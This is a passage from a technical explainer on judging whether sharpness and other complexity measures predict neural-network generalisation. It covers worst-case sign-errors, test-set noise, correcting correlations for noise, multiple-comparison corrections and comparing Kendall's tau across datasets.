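With all seven hyperparameters fixed, each group contains one run, so there is no pair to compare. For the same reason, Jiang and colleagues could not extend K to the full set of hyperparameters, because both the conditional entropy and the conditional mutual information become zero. The five repeats would give five runs per configuration, and a local permutation test could shuffle among them. These runs differ only in their seed, so no hyperparameter can be a common cause. But the test would then cover only differences between seeds, not differences between configurations.

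Finding no correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap when the hyperparameters are fixed is only weak evidence that flatness has no effect on the gap. Suppose a high learning rate reduces the gap by making networks flatter. If the hyperparameters almost completely determine sharpness, the seeds of one configuration will have nearly equal sharpness and nearly equal gaps, so the test will usually find no correlation even though flatness is the cause. Conditioning on a hyperparameter removes its effect as a common cause, but it also removes the differences in sharpness that the hyperparameter produced, which may be most of the variation in sharpness.

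An association among seeds can also have a common cause. Training stops only approximately at the target loss, and stopping at a slightly lower loss may give a seed both lower sharpness and a smaller gap.

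## What do average correlations and noisy test scores hide?

Magnitude-aware sharpness, the best measure in the 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, had a Psi of 0.516, so on average it misordered about 24 per cent of the pairs it compared. A measure could get this average by misordering about a quarter of the pairs everywhere in the grid, or by ordering every pair correctly in three quarters of the grid and every pair wrongly in the rest. A theorist could learn much more from the second pattern.

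A grid with one run per configuration cannot separate these cases, because each pair of configurations gives only one comparison, which is either right or wrong. In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) trained every configuration ten times. Their 1,000 configurations combined five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training-set sizes from 6,250 to 50,000 images, and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The networks resembled those of the 2019 study but had no dropout or weight decay. Training stopped at a cross-entropy of 0.01. The team excluded 300 of the 10,000 runs because they did not reach that loss or a training accuracy of 99 per cent, and computed 24 complexity measures adapted from the 2019 list for the rest.

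An environment, in their terminology, is a pair of configurations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as depths 2 and 3 with everything else equal. Ten runs of each configuration give 100 pairs of runs. The sign-error of a measure in that environment is the average over these pairs of

½ [1 − sign(difference in gap) × sign(difference in measure)]

The sign-error is 0 if the measure always predicts the direction of the change in the generalisation gap, 0.5 if it does no better than chance, and 1 if it is always wrong. The worst-case sign-error, which Dziugaite and colleagues call the robust sign-error, is the largest value over a family of environments, while Psi corresponds to the average value. If each pair of configurations is counted in both orders, the grid has 16,000 environments and 1.6 million pairs of runs.

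### Every measure was always wrong somewhere

All 24 measures had a worst-case sign-error of 1, meaning that each predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one environment. Several still did well on average, including the path norm and PAC-Bayes flatness measures, and some had low sign-errors in 90 per cent of the environments.

The failures depended on which hyperparameter changed. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would shrink the generalisation gap. A typical bound has the form √(c/n), where n is the number of training examples, but it need not shrink with more data because c depends on the trained weights and can grow with n. For some shallow, narrow networks, the product of the layers' norms grew so fast with n that the measure rose while the gap fell.

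When only the learning rate changed, norm-based measures did better than the others. Measures did much worse when depth changed, and many failed in most of those environments. The exceptions were a few PAC-Bayes measures. One of these, magnitude-aware flatness, depends on how large a random perturbation the network can withstand when the perturbation is scaled to the size of each weight. It did well when depth changed from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all its failures came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted heavily.

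The effect of width was also hard to predict, with worst-case sign-errors close to 1 for every measure. This is partly because all the networks had far more weights than they needed, so widening them barely changed the generalisation gap.

Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that a theory's strength shouldn't be summarised by an average over experimental settings, because a theory is only as good as its weakest prediction. They started from the worst case and then searched for the conditions behind each failure. One PAC-Bayes measure, tested on SVHN alone, had a sign-error above 0.01 in only ten depth environments, which Psi would have averaged with thousands of successes. All ten involved very wide networks trained with small learning rates on 6,250 images.

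They also showed that averaging can easily hide a failure. When they merged all the environments with the same change, such as depth 2 to depth 3, regardless of the other hyperparameters, magnitude-aware flatness and a version of the path norm had worst-case sign-errors well below 1.

### When an average is the right summary

Judging a measure by its worst environment is a severe test, and it becomes more severe as a study adds environments. If a measure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing completely in any given environment, it has a 95 per cent chance of failing completely in at least one of 3,000 independent environments. A single such failure gives it the same worst-case sign-error as a measure that fails in all of them.

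The estimated worst case is also biased upwards, because researchers estimate each sign-error from only 20 runs. If a measure gave each run a random number, its true sign-error would be 0.5 in every environment, but its estimated sign-error would have a standard deviation of 0.13. The largest of 3,000 such estimates would typically exceed 0.9. Dziugaite and colleagues write that no measure had a better worst-case sign-error than a coin flip, but a coin flip's estimated worst case would be far above 0.5.

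Their own results support the view that a measure can be useful without being right everywhere. In a separate experiment, they used each measure to predict the size of the generalisation gap, fitting one straight line for all 1,000 configurations to minimise the largest error in any configuration. Many measures beat a baseline that predicted the same gap for every network, so those measures carried some information that held across all the configurations.

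They also argue that a theory needs a limited scope, using the support vector machine as an example. This linear classifier separates the training data with the smallest possible weights that give each example a minimum score. A bound based on the norm of those weights can explain why the classifier generalises. But multiplying the trained weights by ten multiplies the norm by ten and changes no prediction, so the norm cannot be a cause of the error. Requiring a measure to track the error under every possible intervention would rule out this norm, even though it can be informative when the weights are not rescaled.

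The choice of summary should therefore depend on the claim. Anyone who claims that flatness explains generalisation has to account for every environment where it fails. An average is more useful for picking a good network from a large set, where the main concern is how often the measure is right in similar sets. The average still depends on the hyperparameter grid. On CIFAR-10, no measure in the 2020 study predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip on average, while several measures in the 2019 study did. The two studies used different hyperparameters, and most of the 2019 networks had dropout.

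### Noise from a finite test set

Some of a complexity measure's apparent failures come from noise in the test errors. If a network's true error is 10 per cent, its measured error on 10,000 test images has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If a second network has a true error of 10.3 per cent and is tested on a separate set of the same size, the measured errors will be in the wrong order about one time in four. A perfect complexity measure would then appear to be wrong. Testing both networks on the same images reduces the problem but does not remove it.

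Dziugaite and colleagues reduced this problem with a weight for each pair of runs. Let d be the difference between the two measured gaps, m the number of test images, and ε = d/2. If both measured gaps are within ε of their true values, their order must be correct. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent outcomes can stray from its expected value, and it gives a probability of at most 2e^(−2mε²) that one measured gap is off by ε or more. The probability that both are close enough, and hence that the order is correct, is then at least

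χ = (1 − 2e^(−2mε²))²

They kept a pair only if χ was above 0.5, and gave it a weight proportional to χ − 0.5. For 10,000 test images, this requires 2e^(−20,000ε²) to be below 0.293, so ε must be above 0.0098. The measured gaps must therefore differ by more than 1.96 percentage points:

| Difference between the measured gaps (percentage points) | χ | Weight before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 |
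| 2 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

For a difference of 1 point, 2e^(−0.5) is 1.21, so the bracket is negative and the inequality guarantees nothing. The published formula squares the bracket without first setting negative values to zero. Taken literally, it would give weights of up to 0.5 to the noisiest pairs, those that differ by less than 0.56 points. The original code probably avoided this, since otherwise many more width environments would have survived the filter. Nakai and colleagues print the same formula in their 2026 benchmark, so anyone who reimplements it should set negative brackets to zero.

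The filter is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error of 50 per cent. At an error of 10 per cent, a difference of 2 points is nearly five standard deviations even with separate test sets, so the order is almost certain although χ is only 0.53. The filter therefore drops many pairs whose order is not really in doubt. It also limits the results to differences of about 2 points or more, while practitioners often choose between networks that are closer than that.

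An environment may have only a few pairs left after the filter. To avoid relying on too few, Dziugaite and colleagues calculated an effective sample size from the weights κ:

n_eff = (Σκ)² / Σκ²

If k pairs have equal weights and the others have none, n_eff is k. If ten pairs differ by 4 points and five pairs by 2 points, n_eff is 10.6, because the five lightly weighted pairs add little. They discarded environments with an n_eff below 12, reasoning that 12 samples estimate an average to within about a third of a standard deviation. This left only 328 of the 4,000 width environments.

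The cut-off of 12 pairs is lenient because pairs that share runs are not independent. Twelve pairs can come from as few as seven runs, three of one configuration and four of the other. A random measure would order all twelve wrongly with probability 1 in 35. With all 100 pairs from 20 runs, the probability would be 1 in 184,756. A sign-error of 1 is therefore strong evidence of a systematic failure in environments with many runs, but weak evidence in those with few.

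When Dziugaite and colleagues switched the filter off, the average sign-error rose for many measures, while the worst case seemed unaffected. They attribute the rise to noise, which pushes the sign-error towards 0.5. Part of the rise may instead come from the filter keeping the pairs with the largest differences in generalisation gap, which are probably easier to order even without noise.

The filter also misses a failure that can occur without noise. Zhang and Louis point out that a measure can change enormously between networks that generalise almost equally well. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. With the smallest training sets and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 with ordinary gradient descent plus momentum and about 0.1 with Adam. Lowering Adam's learning rate to 0.001 brought the path norm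 back to 100,000 or more. These changes barely affected the test error. Because the filter drops pairs with similar gaps, it never counts such a change against the path norm, which was among the better measures on average in 2020. Zhang and Louis therefore recommend checking that a measure stays stable when the network's performance does.

### How noise pulls tau towards zero

Noise lowers tau even for a perfect measure. To quantify this, Jiang and colleagues created a noisy oracle, which equals the generalisation gap plus normally distributed noise. Without the noise, its tau would be 1. Tau fell to 0.714 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, or 2 percentage points, and to 0.438 when the standard deviation was 0.05.

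A simple model reproduces these figures. Suppose the gaps are normally distributed across networks with standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The correlation between the gap and its noisy version is s/√(s² + σ²), and converting it to Kendall's tau gives

tau = (2/π) arctan(s/σ)

With s set to 4.1 percentage points, the formula matches the 2019 results closely:

| Noise (percentage points) | Tau of the oracle | Tau from the formula | Psi of the oracle |
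|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.85 | 0.682 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.71 | 0.487 |
| 5 | 0.438 | 0.44 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.241 | 0.25 | 0.136 |

(The figures for 1 and 10 points come from a separate set of calculations, in which tau was slightly higher for 2 and 5 points, at 0.726 and 0.456.)

The effect of noise depends on its size relative to the spread of the gaps. The test-set noise of 0.3 points would limit a perfect measure to a tau of 0.95 in the 2019 grid. If the true gaps had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, as can easily happen in a study of similar networks, the limit would be 0.66. A low tau may then be due more to the choice of networks than to the measure. Training networks that generalise very differently raises the limit, but also makes the common causes described in the previous section more likely.

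As noise increases, ψ falls faster than τ because it compares networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, whose generalisation gaps are closer together. With noise of 2 points, the oracle's ψ was 0.717 for depth, which changed the gap a lot, and 0.360 for width, which changed it little.

The oracle can also be used to judge real measures. Jiang and colleagues noted that magnitude-aware sharpness had a higher Psi than the oracle with 2 points of noise. But its tau was lower, at 0.484 compared with 0.714 for the oracle. By the formula above, ranking networks by sharpness was about as good as ranking them by a gap measured with an error of 4.3 points, which is as large as the spread of the gaps themselves.

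### What a correction for noise can and cannot do

Since noise shrinks correlations by a predictable amount, it is tempting to undo the shrinkage. The standard method, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, uses the reliability of each quantity, the share of its variance across units that would reappear in a repetition of the experiment. The corrected Pearson correlation is

r_corrected = r_observed / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

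A Kendall's tau of 0.40 corresponds to an r of 0.59 if both quantities are normally distributed. If the reliability is 0.9 for sharpness and 0.7 for the gap, correcting for measurement noise raises r to 0.74, which converts back to a tau of 0.53.

Researchers must estimate the reliabilities, and an estimate near zero makes the corrected correlation extremely large. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied the formula to two scores of how hard individual training images are for a network to learn, using two seeds and treating each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 separately. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was greater than 1 in absolute value, which is impossible for a true correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that the mean squared error of the correction remains infinite even if researchers estimate the reliabilities from one set of seeds and the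 correlation from another.

Their alternative is to correct only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper end of a confidence interval for each, which tends to make the correction too small. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2, the method made no correction in 94 per cent of cases with 20 units, 87 per cent with 50 and 12 per cent with 500. It did not improve the mean squared error with 50 units, but with 500 it reduced the error from 0.105 without correction to 0.048.

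In tests of complexity measures, the natural unit is the configuration, and few studies have 500 configurations. Reliabilities are often higher than 0.2, which helps, but the correction still brought no improvement in a simulation with 50 units and reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8. Averaging more seeds is safer because it doesn't involve dividing by an uncertain number. If a single run has a reliability of 0.5, the average of ten runs has a reliability of 0.91.

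Two quantities measured on the same training run share that run's random variation, such as stopping at a slightly lower loss. This shared noise can make their correlation too large, and dividing by a reliability then inflates it further. In Li and Ni's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors of two scores added 0.15 to the estimate. They recommend calculating the two quantities from different seeds, for instance the sharpness from one run of a configuration and the gap from another. With different seeds, their two difficulty scores had a correlation of 0.64 on all 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images, and their method corrected this to 0.88.

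The correction does not remove the error from a shared test set, because that error repeats with every seed and so counts as signal. It also does not remove the effect of a common cause, so it enlarges a correlation produced by the learning rate like any other. It adds no evidence, since dividing an estimate by a number below 1 widens its uncertainty by at least the same factor.

### Do the best-correlated measures choose good networks?

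Nakai and colleagues followed up on concerns raised in 2020 with a benchmark on degraded photographs. They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with five seeds per configuration, and computed 40 measures from the ordinary training images. They tested the networks on corrupted versions of the test images (CIFAR-10-C) and on short sequences of slightly perturbed ones (CIFAR-10-P). The target was training accuracy minus accuracy on the degraded images.

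Some measures that failed on ordinary test images worked on degraded ones. The input-gradient norm, which reflects how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the image, had a Psi of −0.03 with the gap on ordinary images, 0.18 with the gap on corrupted images and 0.22 with the gap on perturbed images. This makes sense because the corrupted and perturbed images are altered versions of the ordinary ones.

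The sign-errors again depended on the hyperparameter. For the architecture from the 2019 study, many measures did no better than chance on corrupted images when the learning rate changed, but a broad set did well when the weight decay changed. A measure with a good average would therefore have been little help to a researcher tuning the learning rate.

They also tested whether the measures could identify good networks. They used each measure to select one run from each of 26 sets, then scored the choice by its normalised regret, which is the chosen run's gap minus the smallest gap in the set, divided by the difference between the largest and smallest gaps. The regret is 0 for the best possible choice and 1 for the worst.

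| Basis for choosing a run | Mean normalised regret | Tau, corrupted images | Tau, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness multiplied by distance from the starting weights | 0.132 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Accuracy on ordinary held-out images | 0.178 | – | – |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | – | – |
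| Loss on ordinary held-out images | 0.435 | – | – |

A measure's correlation was only a rough guide to how well it worked for selection. Adaptive sharpness had the highest tau of all 40 measures on both kinds of image, at 0.35 and 0.50, but it was not among the three best selectors. The input-gradient norm was the second-best selector, although its tau ranked ninth on corrupted images and eleventh on perturbed ones. Psi was a somewhat better guide. The best selector had the highest Psi on corrupted images and was almost level with the highest on perturbed ones.

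Using a measure to choose a network depends only on which run has the lowest value, while tau counts every pair of runs equally. If a measure orders ten runs perfectly, except that it gives the lowest value to the run with the largest gap, that run is in the wrong order with each of the nine others, so tau is (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. Selecting the run with the lowest value would still give the worst run, with a regret of 1.

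The differences among the best selectors are small compared with their uncertainty. The 95 per cent interval for regret was 0.084 to 0.188 for the best selector and 0.111 to 0.255 for accuracy on ordinary held-out images. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because some of the 26 sets share trained runs. The ranking also depends on including only runs with a training loss of at most 0.01, a rule that Nakai and colleagues did not fix in advance. Regret is calculated from the gap rather than from accuracy on degraded images, and the run with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate.

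## How does searching among measures and settings inflate significance?

Nakai and colleagues scored 40 complexity measures on one collection of networks, and Jiang and colleagues scored more than 40 on another. With so many candidates, some will appear to track generalisation by luck. Suppose a researcher tests 40 measures that are unrelated to generalisation and to one another. Each has a 5 per cent chance of producing a p-value below 0.05, so the chance that none of them does is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. The researcher has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one significant result, and should expect two on average.

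Using very few runs lowers the risk of a false positive but doesn't remove it. With six runs, a single test gives a false positive only 1.7 per cent of the time, but 40 tests give at least one 49 per cent of the time. With ten runs, the best of 40 useless measures has a 49 per cent chance of reaching a tau of 0.6 in absolute value, which is higher than the 0.48 of the best real measure in the 2019 grid.

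### How one measure becomes hundreds

The number of tests can be large even if a paper mentions only sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues consider average-case and worst-case sharpness, each in plain and adaptive versions. For worst-case sharpness, the limit can be on the perturbation's total size or on the change to each weight. Each version can also be computed with or without first dividing the network's outputs by their spread, a step that stops sharpness from falling merely because the network has become more confident. These choices give 12 definitions, and trying 12 perturbation radii for each gives 144 combinations.

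The researcher also has to choose a target (the gap in error, the gap in loss or the test error) and a rule for excluding badly trained runs. With three targets and two rules, the 144 definitions give 864 possible taus. Measuring sharpness in single layers would multiply the number again. These taus are far from independent, so the risk of a false positive is lower than for 864 unrelated tests, but much higher than for one.

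A researcher can search without computing many taus. They might look at a scatter plot, decide that three outlying networks failed to train properly, and drop them. If those networks had fitted the trend, the researcher would probably have kept them. The p-value is valid only if the researcher would have made the same choices whatever the data looked like.

### A radius chosen for its correlation

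In two papers on sharpness, researchers chose the setting that maximised the correlation they then reported. In *ASAM*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021) proposed a training method that penalises adaptive sharpness. To show that adaptive sharpness tracks generalisation better than plain sharpness, they trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 under 625 configurations, combining five values each of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. They kept the networks with a training accuracy above 99 per cent and computed four kinds of worst-case sharpness. For each kind, they tried 12 radii from 0.000005 to 1 and selected the one that gave the highest correlation with the generalisation gap.

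| Kind of sharpness | Limit on the perturbation | Selected radius | Tau | Psi | ψ for weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | total size | 0.00001 | 0.174 | 0.259 | −0.297 |
| Adaptive | total size | 0.5 | 0.636 | 0.429 | 0.534 |
| Plain | each weight | 0.0005 | 0.257 | 0.316 | −0.469 |
| Adaptive | each weight | 0.005 | 0.616 | 0.626 | 0.656 |

The comparison is fair in one respect, because all four kinds had the same search. Luck also cannot explain taus above 0.6. If the accuracy filter left only 100 independent networks, the best tau of a useless measure tried at 12 independent radii would exceed 0.18 only 5 per cent of the time. The advantage of adaptive sharpness comes almost entirely from weight decay. For batch size and learning rate, the ψ values of the plain and adaptive versions differ by at most 0.04. An advantage from weight decay is plausible because weight decay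 shrinks the weights, which makes a fixed radius larger relative to them, and adaptive sharpness corrects for this.

The search still affects how to interpret the taus, because Kwon and colleagues report them only at the selected radii. A reader cannot tell whether 0.636 is typical across radii or a peak. Anyone who wants to use the measure on new networks has to pick a radius before knowing those networks' test error.

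The radius can also change what sharpness measures. At a minimum, worst-case sharpness with a small radius ρ is about ½ρ² times the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Elsewhere, as Andriushchenko and colleagues show, it is about ρ times the length of the gradient. At the radius of 0.00001 selected for plain sharpness, and with an eigenvalue of 100, the gradient term is larger when the gradient is longer than 0.0005. Kwon and colleagues computed sharpness on groups of eight training examples, and the gradient on eight examples is rarely that small even when the gradient on the full training set is. The selected version of plain sharpness therefore probably measured gradient size.

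### An order chosen for its correlation

*Rényi Sharpness* measures how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions. One takes the Hessian of a single layer, divides its eigenvalues by their sum so that they add up to 1, and calls the results p₁, p₂ and so on. The Rényi entropy of order α is

H_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

and the sharpness is −H_α. It is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. The order α can be any positive number except 1, and a higher order gives more weight to the largest eigenvalues.

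Changing the order can reverse the ranking of two networks. Suppose a layer of network A has eigenvalues 60, 39 and 1, and the same layer of network B has 70, 15 and 15. At order 2, the sharpness is −0.67 for A and −0.63 for B, so B is sharper. At order 0.5, it is −0.81 for A and −0.95 for B, so A is sharper. If B has the larger generalisation gap, the pair is concordant at order 2 and discordant at order 0.5.

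The researchers calculated the sharpness for 37 orders from 0.0001 to 3. They used 30 of these in the correlation analysis, leaving out orders close to 1 because the estimates there were unstable. For each layer, they plotted the sharpness at the order with the highest correlation. Their learning rates, batch sizes, weight decays and optimisers imply 30 networks for each task on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best taus were between 0.59 and 0.78 for the 21 separate layers and 0.48 for the whole network. The trace of the Hessian had a tau of −0.05.

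The researchers tuned settings for only some of the competing measures. For plain and adaptive sharpness, they tried 13 radii and also kept the one with the highest correlation for each task. These four measures had taus between −0.17 and 0.20 on the same networks. The trace, the weight norm, the Fisher–Rao norm and two PAC-Bayes measures had no such setting to tune. None of the competing measures had 21 layers to choose from. The researchers also computed plain and adaptive sharpness on one batch of 1,000 examples, although earlier studies, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, found better correlations with small groups. A like-for-like comparison of whole-network measures is 0.48 against 0.20, a smaller lead than the layer results suggest.

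Luck explains little of the result. With 30 networks, the best of 30 independent useless orders would have a tau of about 0.26 on average, and the best over all layers and orders would have a tau of about 0.4. Real orders are closely related, so the values expected from luck would be lower. All 21 layers did better than luck would predict.

The paper also includes checks that Kwon and colleagues did not provide. An appendix plots tau against the order for every layer in six tasks and averages the taus over layers. Orders of 0.5 and 1.5 did consistently well across the tasks. To choose between them, the researchers propose using an order below 1 for layers whose eigenvalues form several clusters and an order above 1 for the others. The best order was on the predicted side of 1 in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. The choice of order can still matter a great deal, as tau drops close to zero at some orders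 for several layers of a vision transformer. The evidence for 0.5 and 1.5 comes from the same networks as the correlations, so it shows that the result does not depend on fine-tuning the order, but it is not a test on fresh data.

### Dividing the threshold by the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 40 measures the threshold is 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The chance of at least one false positive is then at most 40 × 0.00125, or 5 per cent, whether or not the tests are independent.

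Six runs can never reach this threshold, because even a perfect ranking has a p-value of 0.0028. Seven runs reach it only with a perfect ranking, since a single discordant pair gives a p-value of 14/5,040, also 0.0028. In a simulation in *Significant subgraph mining for neural network inference with multiple comparisons correction*, the Bonferroni false positive rate likewise fell quickly to exactly zero as the number of tests grew, because no p-value could be small enough to pass the corrected threshold.

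The table compares the taus needed for significance with the best tau that 40 independent useless measures typically produce:

| Runs | Tau needed for one measure | Tau needed for 40 measures with Bonferroni | Median of the best absolute tau among 40 useless measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.87 | impossible | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
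| 30 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 2,100 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Searching among measures is mainly a danger for small studies. With the 2,100 networks of the 2019 grid, the best of 40 useless measures would have a tau of about 0.03, which is too small to mistake for a useful result.

Holm's variant is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, and stops at the first failure. *Nonparametric relevance-shifted multiple testing procedures for the analysis of high-dimensional multivariate data* notes that the gain is minimal when there are many tests and few real effects. With 40 measures and six runs, Holm's variant changes nothing because the smallest p-value already fails the first comparison.

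Bonferroni limits the chance of getting any false positives, whereas Benjamini and Hochberg's method limits the false discovery rate. In the notation of *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, this rate is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of significant results and V is the number of those that are false positives. The method therefore allows some false positives if there are many true ones. The researcher sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.00125, and declares the first k results significant. With six runs, three measures that each rank the runs perfectly would be enough, because their p-value of 0.0028 is below 3 × 0.00125 = 0.00375, but two would not. If the three are versions of sharpness with neighbouring radii, however, they amount to one discovery. The method suits a screening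 study, in which later experiments will identify the false positives, better than a claim that one particular measure works.

### Why related measures make Bonferroni too strict

The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case, in which the false positives of different measures never coincide. But complexity measures often overlap heavily. Suppose 40 measures fall into four families of ten, and the members of each family always rank the networks in the same order. There are then only four separate chances of a false positive. Without correction, the chance of at least one is about 19 per cent instead of 87 per cent, and a threshold of 0.0125 would reduce it to 5 per cent. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00125 reduces it to 0.5 per cent, but makes the test more likely to miss real associations.

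### A permutation test on the largest tau

A permutation test can take the overlap into account without any estimate of its size:

1. Make a table with one row for each run, containing its generalisation gap and its values of all 40 measures.
2. Shuffle the gaps among the runs. Each run keeps its own 40 values together.
3. Compute the 40 taus and record the largest in absolute value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The corrected p-value of a measure is the share of shuffles, counting the observed order as one of them, in which the largest tau was at least as far from zero as that measure's real tau.

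The test works because at least one tau value passes a threshold exactly when the largest one does. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on the statistics of brain images, describes the same procedure and explains that shuffling whole observations preserves the dependence between the tests.

With six runs, one can use all 720 orders of the gaps. Suppose the 40 measures put the runs in 40 different orders, none of which is the reverse of another. Then 80 of the 720 orders of the gaps give at least one measure a tau of 1 or −1, so a perfect ranking has a corrected p-value of 80/720 = 0.11, exactly 40 times the uncorrected one. If the measures produce only ten different orders, the corrected p-value is 20/720 = 0.028, which is significant, while Bonferroni would still give 0.11.

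The same test can correct for tuning. The brain-imaging researchers repeat their image-processing step for every shuffle, which makes it part of the statistic. Kwon and colleagues could have repeated their search over 12 radii for every shuffle and recorded the best tau each time. This would have taken little compute, because it requires no new training or sharpness calculations.

If the measures have different numbers of valid runs or many ties, their taus are not directly comparable, because a measure unrelated to generalisation can plausibly reach a tau of 0.5 by chance with eight runs but almost never with 80. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* describes an alternative, proposed by Westfall and Young, that records the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest tau. In either version, runs that share a configuration need restricted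 shuffles. The correction applies only to the p-value. The highest tau is still an overestimate because the researcher picked it for being the highest.

### Choosing on some runs and testing on others

Held-out confirmation removes both problems. The researcher divides the configurations into two sets and uses the first to choose the measure, radius, layer, target and exclusion rule. They then test only that combination on the second set, using the ordinary 0.05 threshold however many combinations they tried on the first. The tau from the second set also avoids the bias that comes from picking the highest tau on the first.

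The two sets of runs must not share configurations. If seeds 0 to 4 of each configuration are in the first set and seeds 5 to 9 are in the second, a chance match between the configurations' sharpness and their generalisation gaps will appear in both. For the same reason, the second set should preferably use different test images.

Choosing a measure on one half of the configurations and testing it on the other leaves a smaller sample for each step. With 20 configurations and 40 measures, a Bonferroni correction on all 20 requires a tau of 0.52 for significance. Splitting them into ten and ten requires 0.51 on the second ten, which is hardly easier, and choosing on the first ten may select the wrong measure. If one measure had a true tau of 0.5 and the other 39 were useless, a useless one would rank highest on the first ten about half the time. Splitting is more attractive when half of the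 runs are enough to choose a measure well.

New datasets or architectures can serve as the second set. *Rényi Sharpness* covers six tasks, so one could choose the order on five and report tau on the sixth. The paper also reports tau for two collections of models that other groups had trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs: 0.82 for 56 vision transformers and 0.67 for 72 fine-tuned copies of the image model CLIP. These results would be strong confirmation if the order and the layer had been chosen beforehand, but the paper names no fixed order for them, and it uses the whole network for the first collection and only the last layer for the second.

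## Why can a correlation be significant on one dataset and not on another?

Suppose a researcher trains ten networks on each of two datasets and computes Kendall's tau between sharpness and the generalisation gap. On the first dataset, 10 of the 45 pairs of networks are discordant, which gives a tau of 0.56 and a p-value of 0.03. On the second, 15 pairs are discordant, which gives a tau of 0.33 and a p-value of 0.22. These results do not establish that sharpness tracks generalisation on the first dataset but not on the second, because neither p-value tests the difference between the two taus. In 2006 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one is often not significant itself.

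### Comparing two taus

The Fisher transformation, which gives confidence intervals for tau, also gives a test of the difference between two taus. If ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the transformed taus from n₁ and n₂ independent runs, then

z = (ζ₁ − ζ₂) / √[0.437/(n₁ − 4) + 0.437/(n₂ − 4)]

follows roughly a standard normal distribution when the true taus are equal. Here the transformed values are 0.626 and 0.347, and the square root is 0.382. That makes z equal to 0.73 and the p-value 0.46. Two datasets with the same true tau would differ by at least this much almost half the time.

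Small studies often find a significant correlation on one dataset and not on another, even when the true correlation is the same on both. If the true tau is 0.5 on both datasets, a test with ten runs has about a 50% chance of reaching significance on each, so about half of such studies will find a significant result on only one. With ten runs on each dataset, if the observed tau is 0.33 on one, it would have to be 0.80 on the other for the difference to be significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 0.56 and 0.33, a researcher would need about 90 runs on each dataset.

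The formula assumes that the two sets of runs are independent. Studies often train the same configurations on both datasets, and a configuration that produces unusually sharp networks on one is likely to do so on the other. In that case, a cluster bootstrap that resamples configurations and computes both taus from each resample gives an interval for their difference, provided there are more than a handful of configurations.

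### Spread, noise and hyperparameters

Even a clearly significant difference between two taus does not show that the datasets differ in how sharpness relates to generalisation. Several features of an experiment can change tau:

| Explanation | Effect on tau | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer runs | Same on average, but less certain | Test the difference between the taus |
| Narrower spread of gaps | Moves towards zero | Compare the spreads, and the slope of the gap against the measure |
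| More noise | Moves towards zero | Compare the variation between seeds with the variation between configurations |
| Different hyperparameter ranges | Can move either way | Recompute both taus on configurations common to the two datasets |
| A real difference between the datasets | Can move either way | Match everything else and repeat with new configurations |

The second explanation is known in statistics as restriction of range. Suppose the gap rises in a straight line with sharpness, with the same random scatter around the line everywhere, and both quantities are normally distributed with a Pearson correlation of r. On another dataset the relation is the same, but the networks' sharpness has only a fraction k of the original spread. The correlation becomes

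r′ = k r / √(1 − r² + k² r²)

A tau of 0.60 corresponds to an r of 0.81. Halving the spread of sharpness across runs lowers r to 0.57 and tau to 0.38, and quartering it lowers tau to 0.21. With ten runs, a tau of 0.60 is significant and a tau of 0.38 is not, even though the relationship between sharpness and the generalisation gap is the same in both cases.

The slope of a line fitted to generalisation gap against sharpness helps to identify why a correlation is significant on only one dataset. A narrower range of sharpness changes neither the slope nor the scatter around the line. Noise in the measured gaps increases the scatter but leaves the slope unchanged, while noise in the sharpness values flattens the line. This check fails if the range is narrow because the researcher discarded networks with large gaps, since that also flattens the line.

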